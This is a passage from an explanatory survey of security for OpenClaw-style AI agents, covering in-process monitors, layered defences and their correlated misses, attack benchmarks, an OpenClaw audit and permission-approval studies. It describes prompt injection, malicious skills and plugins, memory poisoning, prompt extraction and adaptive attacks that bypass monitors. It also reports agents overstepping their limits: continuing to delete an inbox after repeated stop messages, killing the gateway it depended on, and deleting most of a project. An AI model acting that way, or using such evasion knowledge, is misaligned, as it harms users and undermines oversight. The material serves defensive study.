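AgentWard's prototype is an OpenClaw plugin that inspects messages and tool calls through OpenClaw's hooks, so users can add it without changing OpenClaw. But like any monitor inside the harness process, it has no protection from the other plugins there. A malicious plugin could delete AgentWard's warnings, replace the function that blocks calls, or open a file directly, without a tool call for AgentWard to inspect.

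The scan's timing makes this worse, because the prototype checks for malicious skills and unsafe settings just before the harness builds the model's input. By then OpenClaw has loaded AgentWard and probably the other plugins, so a malicious plugin may already have run its code. AgentWard's layers are designed for a system in which any part may be compromised, but the prototype cannot work if its own process is compromised.

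*enclawed* (2026) presents a hardening framework for such assistants. It explains that OpenClaw's plugin loader does not verify signatures, so a security plugin is loaded with no more verification than the plugins it is supposed to guard against. The paper argues that the host has to check plugins before any of their code runs and prevent changes afterwards. It describes OpenClaw as unlikely to adopt such constraints because they conflict with the kind of product it is.

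Another option is to move the defence out of the process. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, compare three places to put it:

| Form | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A skill with safety rules | Easy to install and change | The model may ignore it, and an attacker can tell the agent to remove it |
| A plugin | Enforces its rules in code, at little running cost | Recognizes only the risks its authors described |
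| A watcher, a second agent outside OpenClaw | Harder for a compromised agent to switch off | Needs a second system and more computing |

Liu and colleagues rank the watcher as the safest, and it doesn't share a process with other plugins. But it receives information about OpenClaw's activity through skills and a plugin inside OpenClaw, so a malicious plugin might send it false information or cut it off. The watcher also updates its own skills and memory, which could expose it to the same kind of poisoning as the agent it monitors.

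### Fifteen threats and twenty marks

Deng and colleagues list 15 threats and mark the layers that should mitigate each one. The table groups the threats by their marks.

| Layers with a mark | Threats |
|---|---|
| Initialization only | Malicious plugins |
| Input only | Prompt injection; extraction of the system prompt |
| Memory only | Memory poisoning |
| Decision only | Goal hijacking; bypass of the model's alignment policies |
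| Execution only | Arbitrary code execution; privilege escalation; data exfiltration; spread to other machines |
| Initialization and execution | Leaked credentials; insecure configuration |
| Input and execution | Malicious files |
| Memory and decision | Context drift, a gradual departure from the task |
| Decision and execution | Manipulated choice of tools |

In the scheme, ten of the 15 threats depend on a single layer and have no backup if that layer fails. The execution layer has eight of the 20 marks. Without it, four threats would have no defence, and only context drift would still have two layers.

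The marks are design judgements. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often each layer succeeds, so a layer that stops half of all attacks would get the same mark as one that stops nearly all.

The table may also understate the protection, because one attack can involve several threats. It marks prompt injection only for the input layer. But if an injected instruction makes the agent send out a private file, the attack also counts as data exfiltration, which the execution layer covers. The gap is more serious when an attack does all its harm within one stage. If an attacker gets the agent to reveal its system prompt in an ordinary reply, the execution layer may have no dangerous command to block.

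The malicious skill in AgentWard's case study doesn't fit the table well either. Deng and colleagues discuss malicious skills under "malicious plugins", which the table marks only for initialization, but the decision and execution layers stopped the attack. They could do so because a skill's instructions, unlike a plugin's code, work through the model and its tool calls.

### The arithmetic of layering

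Suppose each of five layers misses 10% of attacks. If every attack has to pass all five and their misses are independent, the chance of getting through is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. If all five miss the same attacks, the chance is 10%, and four of the layers add nothing. The coverage table suggests that the first figure would rarely apply even if the misses were independent, because no threat has more than two marks. Two independent layers would let 1% of attacks through, and a threat that only one layer covers would still succeed 10% of the time.

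Most real cases fall between independence and complete overlap. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10%, this gives 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and found that estimates from single layers understated how many attacks got past the whole defence.

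*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much checks on agents' actions overlap. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. One layer consisted of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
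| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A second judge thus added much less than its own accuracy would suggest. Using judges from different companies helped little. If referring an action to a person doesn't count as stopping it, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions. Adding the patterns reduced this to two.

Yang could not determine why judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any model to assess, but estimates of how much of the overlap in their failures this explains ranged from 32% to 62%. Yang found no link between the patterns' misses and the judges' misses, though the data weren't sufficient to establish that they are independent.

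Developers had tuned or patched the patterns on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, which covered areas such as cloud accounts and databases, the patterns missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. An independent layer is of limited use if it misses half of what it should stop. Making a layer more accurate doesn't necessarily help either. An extra set of cloud rules reduced the patterns' own miss rate by 20%, but the groups of three judges in the test already stopped every additional action the rules caught.

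False alarms also accumulate, because any layer can block an action. If five layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 23%.

An attacker can also try more than once. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attacks are seldom independent, since an attacker can learn from each refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks adapted to each defence bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. Yang's test used no adaptive attacker, so its miss rates probably understate the risk from someone who knows the patterns and can write a command that matches none of them. A sandbox without network access is less vulnerable to repeated attempts because it doesn't have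 to recognize an attack, although a flaw in it can still let one through.

### Layered defences in tests

Several groups tested defences for agents in 2026. They used different attacks and models, so their results are more useful for understanding how each defence works than for ranking the defences.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) combines a plugin with separate services. The plugin checks messages, tool calls and tool results at ten points. A scanner uses a language model to examine suspicious tool results, and a proxy checks tool calls against a fixed policy. PRISM also adds up signs of risk during a session into a score. As the score rises, PRISM first warns the model, then blocks risky tools and finally stops the agent from starting sub-agents. The score falls over time, so a patient attacker can keep it low by spacing out the steps of an attack.

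Li ran five configurations on 80 cases, 44 attacks and 36 harmless ones. Without PRISM, every case went through.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases blocked | Time exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 18 (41%) | 8 (22%) | Less than 0.1 ms |
| Plugin | 20 (45%) | 7 (19%) | 0.6 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 24 (55%) | 5 (14%) | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 42 (95%) | 5 (14%) | 15.8 s |

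The jump in the last row comes from the proxy handling a different kind of attack, rather than from the layers backing one another up. The 18 additional attacks blocked are the test's 18 cases of tool abuse, such as calls to forbidden tools, and the other configurations blocked none of them. The proxy's fixed rules made no mistakes on these cases or on 15 harmless tool calls. The full system made all seven of its errors on the remaining 47 cases, where it had to recognize suspicious text or behaviour.

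The long delays come from the scanner's model, which ran on a local machine. Half of all cases took less than 2 milliseconds. The scanner reduced false alarms but cannot correct all of them, because PRISM treats text with a very high pattern score as malicious without running the model on it. When the scanner was unavailable, PRISM raised the session's risk score as a precaution, so it blocked harmless training material that quoted an attack.

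Li wrote the cases by hand and calls the results preliminary. PRISM also assumes that the harness process is intact, so it doesn't solve the problem of malicious plugins.

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, put four checks in front of OpenClaw's tool calls: a list of safe commands, a judge of intent, patterns for dangerous commands and a sandbox rule. Risky calls then wait for a person's approval. They ran 47 attack scenarios with each of six models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The share of attacks stopped rose from 83% to 91.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 17% to 19% with DeepSeek V3.2.

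Across the six models, 156 of the 282 attacks succeeded without the extra checks, and the checks stopped 18 of those, or about 12%. The choice of model mattered much more than the extra checks. The pattern check took less than 50 milliseconds per call, but Shan and colleagues did not measure false alarms. The checks also run on each call separately, so they can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

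Other systems rely more heavily on a model's judgement:

- *StepGuard* (2026) reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2% without lowering task completion. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, it reduced them only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds.
- With *AIRGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's authority before it acts, 8.8% of attacks succeeded with one model and 9.9% with another. The most common reason was that the guard did not recognize the decisive action as risky.
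- *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested its components separately. Checks on individual inputs, tool calls and results left 15.0% of attacks successful on one benchmark, compared with 36.6% for broader checks on tasks and roles.

Removing a feature was one of the more reliable ways to reduce successful attacks. SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, has eight of the 11 defences listed in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). With one model, it reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 29.6%. Part of the reduction came from SeClaw having no loader for plugins bundled with skills, which made all 20 attacks of one type impossible. Its simpler configuration ruled out six of ten attacks of another type. Blocking these attacks didn't require detecting them, but users lose bundled plugins and some settings.

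## Tests of four agent designs and of OpenClaw itself

OpenClaw's variants differ in how much code they contain and how much of it they confine. In a study published in May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested which of these differences matter. They sorted OpenClaw and its variants into four groups, chose the project with the most GitHub stars from each, and ran the same 16 attack scenarios against all four.

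| Agent | Group | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | Many features, with the sandbox off by default |
| IronClaw | Security-focused | A rewrite in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, with tools running in WebAssembly |
| Nanobot | Minimal | A core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, with most functions moved into tools |
| NemoClaw | Wrapper | Unmodified OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's container, with a separate gateway that filters network connections |

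In 11 scenarios, the attacker had permission to message the agent. In the other five, the attack came through a skill. The attacker knew the agent's source code and default settings but had no direct access to the machine.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same saved state before every test. They used eBPF programs in the kernel to detect the event that defined a successful attack, such as a write to a protected file, and to track any processes and containers the agent started. An agent therefore could not hide an action by undoing it or leaving it out of its reply. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials.

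### Which protections made the difference

The table shows how many attacks succeeded with Qwen3.5-122b, the study's main model. It leaves out scenarios that did not apply to an agent, usually because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
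| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A sandbox around files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

On the 12 scenarios that applied to all four agents, seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against NemoClaw, compared with four against Nanobot and all 12 against OpenClaw. IronClaw looks safer than NemoClaw in the totals because four scenarios, all involving skills, did not apply to it.

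Sandboxing explains most of the differences. Without a sandbox, OpenClaw let an attacker overwrite its code, change its settings and read its credentials. The other three agents stopped nearly all such attacks, but IronClaw let an attacker change its configuration and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute both failures to minor mistakes.

Comparing OpenClaw with NemoClaw shows the effect of confinement most clearly, because both run the same agent. NemoClaw's wrapper stopped five attacks, four in the sandbox group and one that made the agent fetch an arbitrary web page. It stopped none of the attacks between users or between skills, because those take place inside the container.

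Some of OpenClaw's protections also did not work as described. For example, its security audit searched code for a dangerous function call but recognized only one way of writing it.

Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In the first, a user told the agent a secret and another user got the agent to reveal it. None of the agents isolates one user's session from another's. In the second, an attacker made the agent message someone who had not contacted it. The designs assume that an agent only replies to messages, but no code enforces this.

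These two results matter less for some users. If only the owner can message an agent, it has no second user whose secrets it could reveal. Many owners also want their assistant to start conversations, so they would need a rule about whom it may contact rather than a ban.

### How much depended on the model

Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

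| Model | Attacks that succeeded on OpenClaw | Attacks that succeeded on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122b | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 12 |

The paper concludes that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. This fits the results for IronClaw, where the same five attacks failed with every model, but not those for OpenClaw, where 11 of the 16 attacks failed with GPT-5.5.

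But OpenClaw was not necessarily safer than IronClaw with GPT-5.5. The researchers adapted some prompts to the new models for IronClaw but, to save money, adapted few for OpenClaw, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded more often. OpenClaw's own code had not changed, so any added protection came from the model, and a user who switched models could lose it without noticing.

The two attacks that worked on every agent also depended partly on the model. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw read the other user's secret but masked it in the reply, and OpenClaw did not send the unwanted message.

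### What Nanobot's result says about a small core

Nanobot did best on the 12 shared scenarios, but it ran with its sandbox on, as its documentation recommends. The result therefore may not support the argument that a smaller core is safer because less code can fail. The sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, so a typical installation has the small core without the confinement.

Pirch and colleagues checked each agent for nine protections borrowed from operating systems. Nanobot had only two, a minimized core and partial sandboxing. The sandbox is the more likely reason for the result, because only it can block an attempt to overwrite a settings file.

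To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Nanobot without its sandbox and OpenClaw inside that sandbox. NemoClaw, which confines a large agent, comes close to the second test. It stopped four of the five sandbox attacks and Nanobot stopped all five, so on these attacks confinement helped a large agent almost as much as a small one.

Nanobot's small core did not protect it from hostile skills. All four skill attacks that applied to it succeeded, as they did on OpenClaw. Three of the 11 attacks by a permitted contact also succeeded.

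The scenarios were also a poor test of whether a small core has fewer bugs, because most of the 16 attacks exploited the absence of a protection. An agent without a barrier between users fails the cross-user test even if its code has no bugs. Auditing agents of different sizes with the same effort would be a better test.

### SafeClawBench

Sixteen scenarios can reveal a missing protection, but they give little idea of how often an agent fails across different tasks. *SafeClawBench*, a 436-task benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw with five models. The highest overall attack success rate was 69%.

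The detailed results come from a revised version with 406 tasks, which *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* calls SafeClawArena. Its highest rate was 69.7%, so removing 30 tasks made little difference.

Each task runs the real agent software in a fresh container with fake credentials that contain unique markers. A program then judges the results without using a language model. In some tasks, it looks for the markers in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. In others, it checks whether a planted instruction survived a restart or whether the agent did something the user had not asked for.

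The table gives the average attack success rate over the five models.

| Kind of attack | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Credentials leaking into messages, documents or logs | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
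| All | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

Malicious plugins, which bypass the model, succeeded in all 20 of their tasks on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, but in none on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins. This difference accounts for 20 of the 43 percentage points between OpenClaw and SeClaw in the first row. Without those tasks, the attack success rates would be 60% for OpenClaw and 31% for SeClaw, so the lack of plugin support explains only part of SeClaw's advantage.

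The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

SeClaw greatly reduced successful attacks with the two GPT models but hardly changed the overall rate with the other models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did worse than OpenClaw on three of the four kinds of attack. Tampering with memory or settings succeeded 61.7% of the time, up from 53.3% with OpenClaw. The success rate rose from 32.2% to 41.1% for credential leaks and from 58.0% to 71.0% for hidden instructions.

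The paper attributes the worse results on tampering and hidden instructions to SeClaw's more rigid tool calls. On OpenClaw, the model wrote a notification in its own words and often left out the credential. SeClaw gave it a form with required fields, and the model filled in the real value. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test SeClaw's defences separately, so the cause could be something else, and it's unclear how much each defence contributed. SeClaw's memory checks, for instance, came with a drop of only about one percentage point on the attacks they should have stopped.

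Although Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rates, on NemoClaw it ran malicious scripts bundled with skills in 16 of 20 tasks, compared with eight for GPT-5.4. The user had explicitly asked the agent to run the script, and Opus was more likely to comply.

The benchmark counts some tasks as attacks even though they involve no attacker. In 11 of them, an honest user asks to see a project's configuration, and the agent fails if it shows the passwords unmasked. Showing them can expose secrets later, for example when somebody shares the conversation, but it is very different from sending a password to a stranger.

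### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit looks for places where the code does not do what its developers intended. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. AI models find candidate flaws in open-source projects much faster than maintainers can check them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. According to OpenAI, each engagement begins in consultation with the maintainer, and security engineers review the findings before passing them on.

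OpenClaw published its own account of the audit in September 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of that account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them critical: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help search for flaws, and people then reviewed the results.

Several causes recurred:

- **Lost permissions.** When one request led to several steps, the limits on the original request did not always carry over to the later steps.
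- **Several names for one thing.** Parts of OpenClaw used different internal names for the same entity. A rule that recognizes only one of the names can miss the others.
- **A gap between check and use.** OpenClaw checked one resource or action but then used or performed another.
- **Outdated permissions.** A long-running task could keep access that somebody had since revoked, because OpenClaw did not check again while the task was running.

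These flaws can occur without a language model, and a better model would not fix them. The lost permissions are a form of the confused deputy problem, because a later step acts with rights that the original request did not have. The outdated permissions violate Anderson's rule that a monitor must check every access.

The gap between check and use had already caused vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes flaws that the security company Cyera disclosed in May. Two were in the code that connects OpenClaw to the OpenShell sandbox. They allowed a program inside the sandbox to read or write outside its permitted directory by acting between the check and the file operation. Another flaw was that OpenClaw relied on the caller to state whether it was acting for the owner. The developers fixed this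 by issuing separate tokens to owners and others, and OpenClaw now uses the token to determine the caller's status.

OpenClaw's developers fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, but the later audit found more gaps between check and use. This suggests that the developers had corrected individual cases without changing the coding habit that produced them. Using the same file reference for both the check and the operation would be a more lasting fix, because nothing could change in between.

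Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fix all the audit findings that needed action. Version 2026.7.33 is a stable release with long-term support. The audit does not show how many flaws remain, because the number found depends on the scope and on how long people and models search.

### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The case study counts attack scenarios, the benchmark gives a percentage of tasks, and the audit counts flaws in the code. Even the two attack tests measure success differently. If an attack works 30% of the time and the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three trials is

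1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

The case study would therefore probably record a success, while a benchmark with many similar tasks would report a rate of about 30%. OpenClaw's score of 16 out of 16 does not mean that every attempt worked. The case study also gives fetching a web page the same weight as overwriting the agent's code.

NemoClaw's results show how much the choice of attacks matters. It stopped five of the attacks that succeeded against OpenClaw in the case study, but its average rate in the benchmark was only 1.8 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's. Many benchmark tasks placed the credentials in the agent's workspace, where NemoClaw's sandbox let the agent read them. The benchmark simulated outside services on the same machine, so a network filter probably had little to block. The two tests also used different versions of NemoClaw.

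An audit has no fixed set of attacks, so it can't produce a success rate. Its findings also depend on what the developers count as a flaw. The benchmark counts a malicious plugin that collects credentials as a successful attack, but OpenClaw's security policy treats plugins as trusted code, so the same behaviour would not count as a vulnerability. An audit can also find a flaw that none of the benchmark's tasks would trigger.

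Severity labels for OpenClaw's flaws can be inconsistent. The Hacker News gives two scores, 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium), for the same flaw in its sandbox connection.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) counts 521 instances of 59 types of weakness in 180 GitHub issues and 162 Reddit posts about OpenClaw's security. One post can contain several instances, and the researchers did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. More users also tend to produce more reports, so a popular agent can look less secure than an obscure one with the same code.

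Settings affect the results too. Pirch and colleagues mostly kept the recommended defaults because they believe users shouldn't need expert knowledge to be safe. OpenClaw's stated position, however, is that "nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default." An expert who turns on the sandbox and limits the network might get much better results, but the default settings are closer to what most users have.

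The benchmark and the case study also tested different releases, OpenClaw 2026.3.12 and 2026.4.15, both older than the versions with the audit fixes. The attacks might still give similar results on a repaired version, because many of them use features that work as designed. Fixing a faulty permission check does not isolate two users' conversations from each other or stop an agent from showing a password to someone who asks for it.

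## Harm within the permissions granted

A monitor or sandbox cannot take account of what the user wanted unless somebody has written that into the policy. Let A be the set of actions the policy allows and W the set of actions the user would want for the task. Perfect enforcement blocks everything outside A, but two errors remain:

- A \ W, the actions that the policy allows although they are wrong for the task
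- W \ A, the actions that the task needs although the policy forbids them

The first error can do harm without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this "harmful misoperation", in which the agent uses the user's own rights to turn a vague goal into irreversible actions that the user did not intend. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's.

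### A reply that breaks no rule

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to answer unanswered emails from suppliers. The policy lets the agent read the whole mailbox and reply to anyone who has written to the owner. It forbids attachments, new recipients and more than 20 messages a day.

1. A printer asks whether the firm can pay €9,000 for a catalogue.
2. The agent searches the mailbox for the budget and finds a message in which the owner told the accountant that the firm could go up to €12,000.
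3. The agent replies that €9,000 is well within the budget of €12,000 and asks the printer to go ahead.

The firm has revealed its limit and perhaps placed an order at a price the owner meant to negotiate. Yet the tool and the recipient were permitted, there was no attachment, and this was the first message of the day. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing, because the printer asked an ordinary question. A sandbox would not have helped either, because the agent needs the mail server to do its job.

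The owner could tighten the policy. Information-flow rules could keep the figure out of the reply if somebody had labelled the accountant's message as private. Restricting the agent to the conversation it is answering would also protect the budget, but then the agent could not look up an old delivery date for the next supplier, and it could still accept the €9,000. If the agent may only write drafts, the owner can catch both mistakes before a reply is sent, but has to read every reply.

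### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how she had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the harness summarizes older material to make room, and the summary left out her instruction.

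Yue repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop, but it continued the clean-up until she reached the computer it was running on and ended the processes herself. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop". Her own messages, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", which Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* quotes, contained other words, so the harness probably passed them to the model as ordinary text.

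Accounts of the damage differ. Many headlines say the agent wiped the inbox. The Indian Express's *When AI agents misfire* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but other users have had the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 28 of them, compaction had removed a user's instruction from the model's input, and in 38 the model ignored an instruction. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed.

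Afterwards, the agent saved a rule to its memory file about asking first. That rule should survive compaction, but it is still text that the model might not follow. OpenClaw had permission to delete mail, so a monitor checking permissions would have allowed the deletions. If the harness had limited the agent to reading mail until Yue approved a list of deletions, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

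### The firewall request

Deng and colleagues report another case from their own tests, with details from the session log. They call the request a basic diagnostic one, but the user mentioned a suspicious crawler, told OpenClaw to "completely eliminate" the risk as soon as possible, and said there was "no need for confirmation".

| What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Listing the network connections | It flagged two outside addresses and also found that OpenClaw's gateway required no authentication |
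| Blocking the addresses in the firewall | Failed, because the firewall tool was not installed |
| Changing OpenClaw's settings to require authentication and accept only local connections | Refused, because the settings file was outside the workspace |
| Restarting the gateway through the system's service manager | Failed, because the manager could not find the service |
| Ending the gateway's process and starting it again by hand | The process ended, but the gateway did not recover |

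The firewall therefore never changed. The last step caused the outage and also cut off the web interface the user needed to reach the agent. The only rule that took effect blocked what was probably the most useful change, and no rule prevented the agent from ending the process it depended on.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the agent exceeded its authority, which is debatable given what the user wrote. A decision layer that compared the plan with the request might well have found that they matched. Their argument that firewall changes and restarts should require explicit confirmation is more convincing, as long as a sentence in the chat cannot switch the confirmation off. In this case, a rule against stopping the agent's own gateway would have been enough.

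### Who writes the policy

Many users run an agent under rules its vendor wrote. For Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic wrote the instructions for the reviewing model, called the classifier, and more than twenty default rules about what to block. Customers can change which services count as trusted, what the classifier blocks and which exceptions apply. By default, only the code repository in use counts as trusted. A developer who changes nothing relies on Anthropic's estimate of what a typical developer would object to.

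Rules that users write themselves are often very broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Interpreter rules are also broad, because a Python program can delete files or start any other command. Auto mode does not apply these broad rules.

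*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was running, and then approved most of the overreaching actions themselves.

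Choosing permissions in advance is hard because nobody knows exactly what a task will need. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 reports. Some policies were too broad, and agents with write access to a whole project overwrote credential files and discarded work that the developer had not yet saved in Git. Others were too narrow and blocked builds or tests. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. One user of the code editor Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

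Permissions can also grow during a task. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that asks the user when an agent tries to open a sensitive path that no rule covers. The user can save the answer as a rule, which then applies to that path whatever command the agent uses. Docker and Landlock, by contrast, require a restart to give an agent wider access than it started with.

A user's answer to a permission request may be right for one task but wrong for the next. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, since an agent that is denied one command for deleting a file can otherwise try another.

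### What a human reviewer catches

An approval prompt usually shows a command but not its effects, which are hard to judge if the command runs a script. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the prompt gave the user too little information. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code, so reviewing that code can't replace an approval prompt.

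Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode.

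| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 (89.6%) |

A person who checked everything auto mode had allowed would have stopped only six more commands. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers with their own files at stake might be more careful. But the testers became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

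Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved agent-written code more often as they gained experience. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, another coding agent. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, the rate rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points). This suggests that the reviewers' habits changed, although all three agents might also have improved over the same period.

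*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so fewer prompts do not always mean less oversight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask users to approve a whole plan or a set of code changes rather than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people may also find them easier to judge than shell commands.

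Because users have limited attention, prompts are most useful for actions whose damage cannot be repaired later. These include sending or publishing information, making payments, revealing secrets, deleting the only copy of a file and giving the agent wider rights. Changes to shared systems also deserve a prompt because they affect people who never agreed to the task. Ordinary project edits can wait for a review at the end. The prompt should show the action's effect, such as the recipient and full text of an email. Even with such a prompt, the owner in the printer example would still have to notice the €12,000.

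### What a model-based reviewer misses

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without review. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and the second is a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.

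In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The reviewer still has to work out what the user wants, which is also the problem with a written policy.

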